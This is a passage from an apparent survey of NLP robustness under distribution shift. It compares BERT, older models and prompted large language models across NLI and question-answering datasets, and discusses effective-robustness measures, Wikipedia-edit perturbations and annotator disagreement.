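A model trained on both the style of question and the type of passage in the test kept 88% of the score. Training on only one of them kept about 70%, little more than the 62% for a model trained on neither. The form of the question can matter even more. HotpotQA and WikiHop both require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, but WikiHop's questions are pairs of an entity and a relation instead of sentences. BERT scored 10.2 on WikiHop when trained on HotpotQA, compared with 52.9 when trained on WikiHop.

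Training on a different dataset can work better than training on the target dataset. On a dataset of Google queries with only 1,300 training examples, BERT scored 30.8 after training on those examples and 35.4 after training on TriviaQA. A mixture of five datasets did almost as well as the best single source of the same total size for each target. The mixture is a safe choice because a developer would not know in advance which source is best.

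### Transfer between inference datasets

Transfer between SNLI and MNLI should be easier, since they have the same three labels and nearly the same instructions to workers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on each corpus and tested them on the other. The table gives accuracy for two of the models.

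| Model and test set | Trained on the same corpus | Trained on the other corpus | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM on MNLI | 76.8 | 59.2 | 17.6 |
| BERT-base on MNLI | 84.0 | 75.5 | 8.5 |
| ESIM on SNLI | 88.0 | 66.4 | 21.6 |
| BERT-base on SNLI | 90.4 | 80.4 | 10.0 |

BERT lost about half as much as ESIM in both directions. Adding ELMo's pre-trained vectors to ESIM helped much less, with losses of 16.0 and 19.5 points.

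Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured the losses differently, comparing each model's score on the new corpus with its score on the corpus it was trained on. By that measure, BERT lost 14.9 points going from SNLI to MNLI but only 3.6 going from MNLI to SNLI, and they inferred that training on several genres helps. But MNLI is the harder test for every model, so their measure makes transfer to MNLI look worse. The transfer losses in the table show no advantage to training on MNLI.

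All six models did badly on SICK, a third dataset, whose creators generated sentence pairs automatically from captions. BERT scored 56.9% after training on SNLI and 55.0% after training on MNLI, partly because SICK defines contradiction more strictly. In one SICK pair, one sentence describes a child running over fallen leaves and the other describes a child lying on a road covered with dead leaves. BERT predicted "contradiction", which is correct under SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene, but SICK labels the pair "neutral".

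Other errors were unrelated to definitions, such as BERT labelling the pair "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" as neutral. The researchers did not train a model on SICK alone, so the size of the transfer loss is unknown.

Researchers still use this kind of test. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) describes experiments with models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI and HANS. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports results for larger models trained on only 32 SNLI examples, with two labels instead of three. The OPT model with 13 billion weights averaged 82.9% on SNLI, 71.9% on MNLI and 57.1% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. The 30-billion-weight model did worse on all three, although scores varied widely between runs.

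Losses can also be very small when only the subject matter changes. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) takes models trained on sentence pairs from computer science papers and tests them on pairs from psychology, engineering and public health. SciBERT, an encoder pre-trained on scientific text, scored 77.1 on computer science and 76.3 on the other fields. RoBERTa lost about 2–3%.

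### Six training datasets and twelve test datasets

A model trained on one dataset has little chance to learn which patterns hold only in that dataset. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which ten teams trained models on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, NewsQA and Natural Questions. The organisers converted these and twelve other datasets to one format, in which every answer is a span of the passage. Teams could see some development data from six of the twelve but did not know what the other six were. The final score was the average F1 on those twelve datasets, whose texts included biomedical abstracts, school exams, film plots and transcribed lectures.

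| System | Six training datasets | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| D-Net, XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 combined | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi, XLNet | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| BERT-large baseline | 76.3 | 61.8 |
| BERT-base baseline | 74.7 | 58.5 |

The two columns use different test sets, so the gap between them does not measure transfer loss. The systems ranked almost the same in both columns. The best teams had mostly replaced BERT with a stronger pre-trained model, while methods aimed directly at transfer improved scores less. One team trained its encoder so that a second network could not predict which dataset an example came from. This raised the average score by 1.9 points for BERT-base but only 0.4 for BERT-large.

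Fisch and colleagues then tested whether BERT-large trailed D-Net only because it had not been trained on the right examples. As in inoculation, they fine-tuned it further on the development data of each of six target datasets, usually about 1,500 questions. Its average F1 on those datasets rose by 4.6 points, less than half of the 11.5 points by which it had trailed D-Net. It caught up on only one dataset, whose questions covered a limited number of relations. Evidently, D-Net was better at reading comprehension in general, and its lead did not depend on chance similarities between training and test data.

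### Rebuilding SQuAD with other text

In all these comparisons, several things change at once, including the passages, the workers and their instructions. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, changed only the source of the passages. They repeated the procedure behind SQuAD 1.1 with the original interface, instructions and time limits, and adjusted the pay for inflation. Workers wrote questions on four kinds of text: Wikipedia articles from the same list that SQuAD drew on, New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each of the four sets has about 7,900 to 10,100 questions. They then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on these sets, as their developers had submitted them.

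The new Wikipedia set tests whether years of competition had made SQuAD's scores unreliable. Developers tend to keep changes that raise the test score, including some that help only on that particular set of questions. If L is a model's average loss, S the old test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the populations from which they come, then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

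The first term on the right measures overfitting to the old test set, the second measures the effect of a change in the data, and the third measures random variation from drawing the new sample. With new Wikipedia passages, the second term should be close to zero, and the third is small because the new set has almost 8,000 questions. Any large difference would therefore point to overfitting.

The average difference was only 1.5 F1 points, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The best models lost slightly more than the weakest (see table), but human scores also fell by 2.7 points, so the new questions were probably a little harder.

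| System (F1) | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123, a variant | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

Changing the source of the text had a much larger effect. Compared with the original SQuAD, the models' average F1 fell by 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Human F1 fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, which shows that the new questions remained answerable. The human readers were the researchers, who had each practised on 500 training questions and compared their answers with the references, so they were better prepared than the crowd workers behind SQuAD's earlier human baselines, who got no feedback.

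The losses varied even between similar models. On New York Times articles, the original XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match, while BERT-large lost only about 2 points of F1. XLNet's larger loss in exact match suggests that it often found the answer but marked its boundaries wrongly. Miller and colleagues ruled out unusual punctuation characters as the cause but did not find another.

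Miller and colleagues also tested whether differences in the mix of questions explained the losses. For example, 8.3% of a sample of SQuAD questions required world knowledge to match the question's wording to the passage's, compared with 18.8% for Amazon. If a model had an F1 of 75 on such questions and 95 on all others, this difference would lower its average by 0.105 × 20, or about 2 points. They did similar calculations with the models' real scores, grouping questions by answer type, by grammatical similarity between question and answer sentence, and by the reasoning required. Each of the three explained at most a small part of the losses.

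People write product reviews and ask questions about them, but few write sentences like those in HANS, so a 17-point loss on Amazon reviews is better evidence about ordinary use. HANS is better for diagnosing errors, because when BERT fails on one of its templates, researchers know which rule would produce the error and can test remedies for it. A change from Wikipedia to Amazon alters the vocabulary, topics and formality of the text and the questions it prompts people to ask. The experiment shows that the source of the text matters, but not which of these differences the models failed to handle.

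More varied training data helped some models. On the Reddit and Amazon tests, Delphi, a shared-task system trained on six datasets, beat every model trained only on SQuAD. Many other systems trained on the same six datasets did no better than expected from their SQuAD scores.

### Whether pre-trained transformers lose less

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared transformers with older models on seven datasets, most for judging sentiment or similarity. They concluded that the performance of pre-trained transformers drops much less when the data change. In their most striking example, the correlation between a recurrent network's similarity ratings and human ratings fell from 75.7 on image captions to 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa's stayed at about 94.

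Their results on inference and reading comprehension support the claim less. For NLI, they trained models on MNLI's telephone conversations and tested them on letters and face-to-face conversations. BERT-base scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. RoBERTa's three scores were within 0.6 points of one another. These models were robust to a change of genre, but the comparison includes no older model, and one such model, ESIM, had also shown no loss on MNLI's unfamiliar genres.

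The reading comprehension test used ReCoRD, a dataset of automatically generated questions about news, divided into questions on CNN articles and questions on Daily Mail articles. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Model | Trained and tested on CNN | Trained on CNN, tested on Daily Mail | Trained and tested on Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | 39.0 | 29.7 | 30.8 |
| BERT-base | 53.2 | 46.7 | 48.2 |
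| BERT-large | 67.2 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| RoBERTa | 71.5 | 72.2 | 73.0 |

The change of news source had little effect, even on DocQA. All four models scored between 0.8 and 1.5 points lower on the Daily Mail questions than models trained on the Daily Mail. When each model's scores on the two sources are compared, DocQA appears to lose 9.3 points, BERT-base 6.6 and RoBERTa none, but the Daily Mail questions are harder for the weaker models, as Hendrycks and colleagues also noticed.

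Other experiments provide better evidence that BERT loses less than earlier models on text from new sources. When models were trained on either SNLI or MNLI and tested on the other, BERT lost about half as much as ESIM. On Miller and colleagues' Amazon questions, BERT-large lost 11.9 points and BiDAF lost 21.0. In Talmor and Berant's experiment, BERT trained on NewsQA reached 77% of the score of BERT trained on SQuAD. For DocQA, the figure was 62%.

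Hendrycks and colleagues found that BERT-large lost about as much performance as BERT-base, so size alone did not explain the advantage. They suggest that more varied pre-training text helps, which would fit RoBERTa's results. They call this a partial explanation because some older models used word vectors learned from far more text than BERT was trained on.

### Later revisions of the same passages

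Many of these datasets use passages from Wikipedia, which its editors constantly change. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used these edits as a natural counterpart to the changes made by programs such as AddSent. For each passage, they searched the article's history for an edit to it and replaced the old version with the new one. They kept a question only if all its reference answers still occurred in the revised text. They tested 42 models on nine datasets, though not every model on every dataset.

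The encoders were hardly affected. On SQuAD 1.1, the F1 of 16 fine-tuned encoders fell by 0.2% to 1.0% of its original value. On SQuAD 2.0, RoBERTa-large had the largest overall loss, at 1.5%. A version of ALBERT had the largest loss on the answerable questions, at 3.1%, while many models improved slightly on the unanswerable ones.

To find out what caused the errors, the researchers compared two sets of 384 SQuAD 2.0 questions. In the first, at least one encoder answered each question correctly before the edit but incorrectly after it. In the second, every encoder answered correctly both times. The purpose of the edit made no clear difference. Vandalism sometimes helped the encoders, and many errors followed improvements in style. The location of the edit mattered more. Among answerable questions, the edit had changed the sentence containing the answer in 65.5% of the cases with errors and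 28.5% of those without.

People checked 210 of the failed cases and judged that 86% could still be answered correctly. In the other 14%, the edit had probably damaged the question, so those errors may not show a weakness in the models.

The damaged questions make the results for large language models harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues collected 234 SQuAD 1.1 questions on which edits had caused encoders to fail, and gave them to other models in their original and edited forms. GPT-4o's responses contained a reference answer 93.2% of the time on the original versions and 85.9% on the edited ones. If about 14% of these questions were damaged too, the damage alone could account for that drop. Llama 3.1 8B fell further, from 87.6% to 73.9%, which is harder to explain this way.

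Losses were also larger on some harder datasets that the researchers had not filtered for encoder failures. Thirteen language models lost an average of 4% on BoolQ, 11–13% on the three AdversarialQA sets and 22% on DROP. The DROP figure is doubtful because many DROP questions require arithmetic, so an edit to one number can change the right answer even if the old answer still appears in the passage. The check by human readers covered only SQuAD. Losses on DROP also varied erratically, from 8% for one small Llama model to 43% for an even smaller one.

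Adding about 22,000 questions with edited passages to SQuAD 1.1's training data raised DeBERTa-large's F1 on the edited challenge questions slightly, from 78.5 to 81.5, but lowered it on the unedited ones from 92.5 to 91.8.

### Drift away from the training text

Large language models are usually pre-trained on Wikipedia, so an edited passage may differ from a version in their training data. A companion study, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), tested whether such differences affect performance. It used eight models with public training data, including several from the OLMo family, and six datasets based on Wikipedia.

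For every edited passage, they found the text from the same article in the model's training data. They then used a separate network that turns passages into vectors to calculate how similar the two were in meaning. They sorted the passages into ten bins by similarity and measured the model's accuracy in each. They left out questions that the model could answer without the passage.

Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 scored 71.1% on the passages most like its training data and 12.5% on those with a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Scores on these yes-or-no questions can be below the roughly 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had removed every question that the model got right without the passage. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would score zero on the rest, so the low score suggests that very unfamiliar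 passages had little influence on the model's answers.

In a linear fit across models and datasets, accuracy fell by about 6.6 points for each 0.1 drop in similarity, though with wide variation. The decline was steep on SQuAD 2.0 and much shallower on HotpotQA. Wu and colleagues suggest that tasks requiring more reasoning depend less on exact wording.

To check that the edits had not made the questions unanswerable, they gave people an equal number of questions from each bin in four of the datasets. Human accuracy did not consistently fall as similarity decreased. This is good evidence that the passages remained readable, but it does not prove that unfamiliarity caused the models' errors. A passage that differs from the version in the training data usually also differs from the version the question's writer saw, so its wording may match the question less well. People can cope with this mismatch,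 but a model that relies on shared words may not, whether or not it has seen the article before. Using the same edited passages to test models trained on different snapshots of Wikipedia would help separate the two explanations.

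## Comparisons across many models, including prompted ones

Models that do well on SQuAD usually do well on text from other sources too. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, XLNet beat BiDAF by 25 points on Amazon reviews, but it also beat BiDAF by 18 points on SQuAD. Its lead on the reviews is therefore weak evidence that it is more robust to a change of text. To separate robustness from overall accuracy, researchers test many models and check whether any of them scores higher on new text than its score on the original test predicts.

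### Effective robustness

The usual measure comes from research on image classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines effective robustness in two steps. Researchers first test many models on ordinary and shifted data and fit a curve β that predicts the shifted score from the ordinary one. For any single model, they then calculate

effective robustness = shifted score − β(ordinary score).

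The curve is often close to a straight line once both scores are on a logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). This scale stretches the ends, so that going from 98% to 99% counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. The fitted line is

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a fit to many fine-tuned models gives w = 0.8 and b = −0.6.

- Model A is fine-tuned and scores 90% on ordinary data. The logit of 0.9 is 2.20, and 0.8 × 2.20 − 0.6 = 1.16, which corresponds to 76%. Model A does score 76% on the shifted data, so its effective robustness is 0.
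- Model B is prompted and scores 80% on ordinary data. The same calculation predicts 62.5% on the shifted data. It scores 70%, so its effective robustness is 7.5 points.

Model B lies above the line, but Model A answers more of the shifted questions correctly. The 2020 paper therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much a new method changes the score on the shifted questions. A method that turned Model A into Model B would have a relative robustness of −6 points. A useful method should be positive on both measures.

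*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) recommends judging any claim of improved robustness against the fitted line relating ordinary and shifted accuracy, because methods that only raise ordinary accuracy also raise shifted accuracy along that line. Its experiments suggest that a network's architecture may not affect the gap between the two scores, while better pre-training data sometimes reduces it.

### More than 350 question-answering models

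Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the measure to reading comprehension in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested over 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion weights, on 16 datasets. The ordinary score came from SQuAD 1.1. The other 15 datasets were Miller and colleagues' four rebuilt versions of SQuAD and eleven from the 2019 shared task, including NewsQA, Natural Questions and DROP.

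The researchers adapted these models to the task in several ways. The models that defined the line were fully fine-tuned with an output layer that marks the answer span in the passage, as in BERT. Prompt fine-tuning trains a model to write out the answer with its existing output layer. Parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA train a small number of weights and freeze the rest. In-context learning leaves all the weights fixed and adds a few solved examples to the prompt, while a zero-shot prompt contains only the passage and the question.

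| Adaptation | Position relative to the line |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, marking a span | On it |
| Few-shot fine-tuning, marking a span | Close to it |
| RXF and FreeLB, training methods meant to improve robustness | No noticeable gain |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Same as training all the weights |
| Full fine-tuning, writing the answer | Somewhat above |
| Few-shot fine-tuning, writing the answer | Above |
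| Zero-shot and in-context learning | Well above |

Among models fine-tuned to mark a span, the SQuAD score predicted the average score on the other datasets, whatever the architecture. Model size made little difference to effective robustness within the BERT and GPT-2 families. Larger models did better on new text, but only in line with their gains on SQuAD.

Prompted models' scores dropped less on unfamiliar text, but from a lower starting point. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model using in-context learning, and the two scored about the same on the other datasets. A developer would therefore have had little reason to prefer the prompted model for unfamiliar text.

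Results differed between the datasets in the average. On the new Wikipedia questions, all models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved slowly until they reached an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD, and quickly after that. On SearchQA, models with better SQuAD scores did only slightly better, and the only prompted models with an advantage were two larger ones, GPT-J and OPT-175B.

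SQuAD was the only training dataset, so the results may differ for models trained on something other than Wikipedia. Most of the fine-tuned models also had only one training run. This matters less here than on HANS, where identical copies of BERT score very differently after fine-tuning. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large again with different random seeds, its effective robustness did not change substantially on average.

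### Why a prompted model can lie above the line

Fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches a model where SQuAD's annotators tend to end an answer and what kinds of questions they often ask. Learning these patterns raises the model's SQuAD score but helps little with questions about Amazon reviews. A prompted model has had less chance to learn them, so it can score lower than a fine-tuned model on SQuAD but answer questions about the reviews equally well.

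In the invented example, suppose that such habits add ten points to Model A's score on ordinary data and nothing on shifted data. A model with the same reading ability but without the habits would score 80% on ordinary data and 76% on shifted data. It would lie 13.5 points above the line, even though it would do no better than Model A on the shifted questions.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated a related problem with image classifiers. It compared models trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on captioned photographs from YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the ordinary test came from the other group's data source.

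Their solution is to predict the shifted score from both ordinary scores, x and y:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b.

In one comparison, this correction reduced the apparent advantage of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6. Awadalla and colleagues used only SQuAD as their reference, so part of the advantage they found for prompting may have the same cause. The correction would be difficult to apply to prompted language models because no single test set represents their training data.

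A model can also drop back to the line while its accuracy improves. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, followed pre-trained image classifiers during fine-tuning. Partway through, the classifiers were well above the line. By the end they had lost most or all of this advantage, although their accuracy had risen on both ordinary and shifted images. Similarly, Awadalla and colleagues found that the effective robustness of GPT models fell as the number of fine-tuning examples grew from 16 to 1,024.

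It is also unclear which tests count as shifted for a model trained on much of the web. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that the models it compares had not trained on similar data. It is safer to test on text written after the model's training ended, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did in November 2026 with new Wikipedia passages. Few of the comparisons below use such text.

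### Choosing harder shifts

A model may appear robust because the new test is too much like the old one. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb, but 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a model.

Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets. They looked for large, varied training datasets, then for test datasets from different sources with dissimilar content. Among the remaining candidates, they prioritized those on which a trained model's score dropped most. For NLI, they trained on MNLI and tested on ANLI, WANLI and ContractNLI, which uses contracts as premises. For reading comprehension, they trained on SQuAD and tested on AdversarialQA, NewsQA and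 SearchQA.

Datasets were chosen for the benchmark partly because models showed large losses on them. This makes the benchmark demanding, but its average losses do not estimate how often models fail on ordinary new text.

Yuan and colleagues also found that as models improved on MNLI, their accuracy on ANLI first fell and then rose, forming a V, so a straight line does not always fit. The researchers suggest that models first get better at a distracting task, such as detecting word overlap, and only later at inference. Another explanation is that ANLI's test pairs are ones that BERT or RoBERTa got wrong, so a model's score may fall as it becomes more like those models. In either case, a model could lie above or below a straight line just because of its position on the V.

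The table compares fine-tuned T5 models with two large language models from OpenAI, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had examples from MNLI or SQuAD in their prompts. The first four columns give accuracy, and the last four give F1.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller T5, fine-tuned | 89.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 63.3 | 93.1 | 51.2 | 63.8 | 37.5 |
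| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 65.2 | 94.4 | 57.5 | 66.4 | 34.8 |
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 71.2 | 50.9 | 55.3 | 53.3 | 82.3 | 57.6 | 54.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 68.1 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 64.1 |

Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuned models for data like the training set and prompted large models for anything else. For these two tasks, the evidence for the second recommendation depends heavily on SearchQA. Over the six shifted tests, text-davinci-003 averages 56.9 and T5-3B 52.4. Without SearchQA, T5-3B leads by 55.9 to 54.4. SearchQA's questions come from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and a large model may be able to answer many of them from memory. ANLI may also favour the prompted models, since people wrote its examples to fool fine-tuned encoders.

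Special training methods helped no more here than in Awadalla and colleagues' experiment. Yuan and colleagues tried five methods, and only FreeLB improved scores on more than half of the datasets, though its gains were mostly small. Adding randomly edited copies of the training examples lowered MNLI accuracy from 89.4% to 65.6%.

### Rerunning the older tests

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked which robustness tests were still difficult. They took 101 pairings of a training set with a test set, covering six kinds of task, from 177 conference papers published between 2020 and 2022. They fine-tuned 19 models ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters.

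Fourteen of the pairings no longer posed a problem, because at least one model scored over 90% on the ordinary data and lost no more than three points on the new data. None of them involved reading comprehension, where no model had both an F1 above 90 on the ordinary data and an equally good score on the new data.

The table gives the best result on some of the other tests among models that scored at least 85% on ordinary data. The gap is that model's ordinary score minus its score on the test, so a negative gap means it did better on the test. The earlier results are for systems without BERT-style pre-training.

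| Test | Earlier systems | Best model, 2023 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 56–64 | 88.4 | 3.0 |
| SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 69–73 | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| Single-word changes | 65.6 | 97.9 | −6.7 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | – | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, subsequence | – | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent | – | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| ANLI, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | – | 66.0 / 53.5 / 49.6 | 26.1 / 38.6 / 42.5 |
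| SQuAD with AddSent (F1) | 36.4 | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| NewsQA (F1) | – | 66.6 | 24.9 |

Gupta and colleagues also list 98.9% for HANS as a whole. This must be a mistake, because the three parts are the same size and their best scores average only 80%.

The results show substantial progress on hypothesis-only cues and single-word changes, but much less on two of the three HANS heuristics. The gap on NewsQA overstates the loss from changing datasets, because Sen and Saffari's BERT reached only 60.1 even after training on NewsQA.

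Better training data may help more than a larger model. A T5 with 11 billion parameters, trained on WANLI, scored only 78.3% on WANLI itself, but on HANS and the "hard" SNLI pairs its accuracy dropped much less than that of models trained on older NLI datasets. Mistral-7B, prompted with a few examples and not fine-tuned, scored below 70% on ordinary NLI data and failed most of the NLI challenge sets, so prompting did not make it very resistant to shortcuts.

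Gupta and colleagues also tested contrast sets with Flan-T5-11B, whose training data included training examples from nearly all the datasets they used. It answered a much larger share of sets entirely correctly than Gardner and colleagues reported in 2020 for ROPES and Quoref, but not for BoolQ or DROP. Having the model write out its reasoning first did not help on any reading comprehension dataset.

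### Newer comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting

Small prompted models still trail fine-tuned encoders on MNLI. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights. Gemma 2 9B scored highest at 80.9%, followed by Phi-4-mini at 80.7%, while Llama 3.2 3B scored only 50.4%. They compare these results with published scores of 91.1% for DeBERTa-large and 92.2% for T5. They chose the best prompt for each model on the same data they used for testing, so the true gap may be slightly larger.

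The result also depended on the examples in the prompt. Phi-4-mini did poorly on MNLI with five or fewer examples, and with one example its answers collapsed into a single label. It needed 15 to match Gemma. Llama 3.1 8B used the three labels in almost exactly the right proportions when given one entailed example, but when given one neutral example instead, about 30% of its answers would have had to change to make the proportions right. A few examples can therefore introduce their own bias, even though the model's weights don't change.

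These models are small and were already old in 2026, and the gap does not appear in all prompted models. When Min and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, it scored 91% on MNLI, about the same as a fine-tuned DeBERTa-large.

*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that fine-tuning large models raised their scores on data like the training set, but their scores on other data dropped sharply. Selecting more complex training examples helped on difficult shifted datasets, and adding examples written by a language model helped on easier ones. Asking the language model to write more complex examples helped on both. Recent large models were still substantially more robust than encoders, and the paper recommends them as the baseline for future work.

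One shifted test is not enough to rank such models. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, OPT-30B and OLMo 2 32B were each trained on 128 MNLI examples with two labels instead of three. OPT scored 89.0% on MNLI and OLMo scored 87.4%. OLMo scored 15 points higher than OPT on ANLI and 18 points higher on PAWS, but 21 points lower on SciTail, a dataset of science questions. Scores varied a lot across the three training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

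The same experiments tested each model at many stages of fine-tuning. At each stage, the researchers predicted the model's score on each shifted test set from its score on the ordinary one, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score, as in effective robustness. They then correlated these differences for pairs of shifted test sets. The correlation was positive for some pairs and negative for others, and the same pair could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. A model that does better than predicted on HANS therefore may not do so on ANLI.

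For reading comprehension, encoders keep an advantage when the task is to mark a span of text and training data are available. *Improving Answer Extraction in Context-based Question Answering Systems Using LLMs* (2026) compares models with up to 1.7 billion parameters using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. Fine-tuning raised BERT-base from 3.6% to 78.0% and Qwen2.5 1.5B from 55.5% to 64.9%. BERT-base scored so low before fine-tuning because it had no trained layer for giving answers. The experiment did not test whether it would keep its lead on another dataset.

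*Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks* (2026) likewise concludes that generative models have limited ability to extract spans. The scoring can exaggerate this limitation, because a correct answer written as a full sentence can get a low F1 and an exact match of 0. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by checking only whether GPT-4o's responses contained a reference answer.

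Lappin judges that both fine-tuned and prompted models still fall far short of humans on inference that depends on word meanings and knowledge of many fields. The encoder experiments behind this view support it for BERT and RoBERTa, but it is probably too pessimistic as a general claim about current large models, which score highly on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new, though fairly easy, sentence pairs.

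### How well NLI benchmarks separate large models

A benchmark is useful for comparing models only if better models get clearly higher scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan and colleagues checked whether they do on SNLI, MNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, where a model picks the more plausible explanation for two events.

Without examples in the prompt, all six of the Llama and Mistral models tested did poorly on every benchmark except αNLI. One example raised accuracy considerably, and using more than about ten added little. With examples, larger models clearly beat smaller ones on four of the benchmarks. On αNLI, the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters both scored around 85%.

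To find out when these abilities develop, the researchers trained two new models on 2 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model overtook a fine-tuned BERT on ANLI and αNLI after about 500 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model was still at chance on HANS, MNLI and SNLI at the end of training. The finished Llama 3.1 8B does better, so a small model may need more text.

They knew what text these two models had trained on, so they also searched it for the benchmarks' wording. Many MNLI and SNLI items shared eight-word sequences with that text, probably because the premises come from public sources, but removing those items did not lower the scores. The check was inconclusive for ANLI because almost every item had some overlap, leaving few for comparison.

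Other benchmarks lose their usefulness as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the best observed. They rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated and found that older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated.

That count depends on how they estimate uncertainty. To keep very large test sets from dominating the results, they treat a test of n examples as if it had only √n examples. On a test the size of MNLI's development set, five leading models with about 91% accuracy would count as highly saturated if their scores were within roughly 2.4 points of each other. With the full number of examples, the scores would have to be within about 0.24 points.

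### When people disagree about the label

Some of the answers still marked wrong on NLI benchmarks may not be errors. ChaosNLI, a dataset from 2020, has 100 new human labels for each of about 1,500 items from SNLI, MNLI and αNLI. In one MNLI pair, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign best. MNLI's label is neutral. Of the 100 people, 66 chose entailment, 32 neutral and 2 contradiction. Llama 3.1 405B chose entailment, which counts as wrong.

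In such cases, labels from a few people depend partly on chance. If five people from the same population had labelled this pair, there is about a 78% probability that at least three would have chosen entailment. If fewer than three had, the dataset would have a different label or none.

Replacing the original labels with the majority label from the 100 annotations changed 32% of the labels in the MNLI sample and 25% in the SNLI sample. These shares do not apply to the full datasets, because the sampled items are much harder than average. On the MNLI sample, the change raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B from 64.0% to 69.7% and that of the 70-billion-parameter model from 57.7% to 67.5%, but one Mistral model's accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

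A correct answer can be equally arbitrary. MNLI labels one pair as contradiction, although 48 people chose entailment and 40 chose contradiction, and Llama's answer counted as correct because it matched the label. When two models score around 91% on MNLI, a difference of one percentage point may therefore reflect which model's answers on ambiguous sentences are closer to those of a few annotators.

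One alternative is to compare the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. Madaan and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where P holds the shares of people choosing each label and Q the model's probabilities. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. For the pair about Liddy's campaign, P is (0.66, 0.32, 0.02). An invented model with probabilities of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) would pick the same label as most people, but its divergence would be 0.11, because it leaves almost no room for the third of people who chose neutral.

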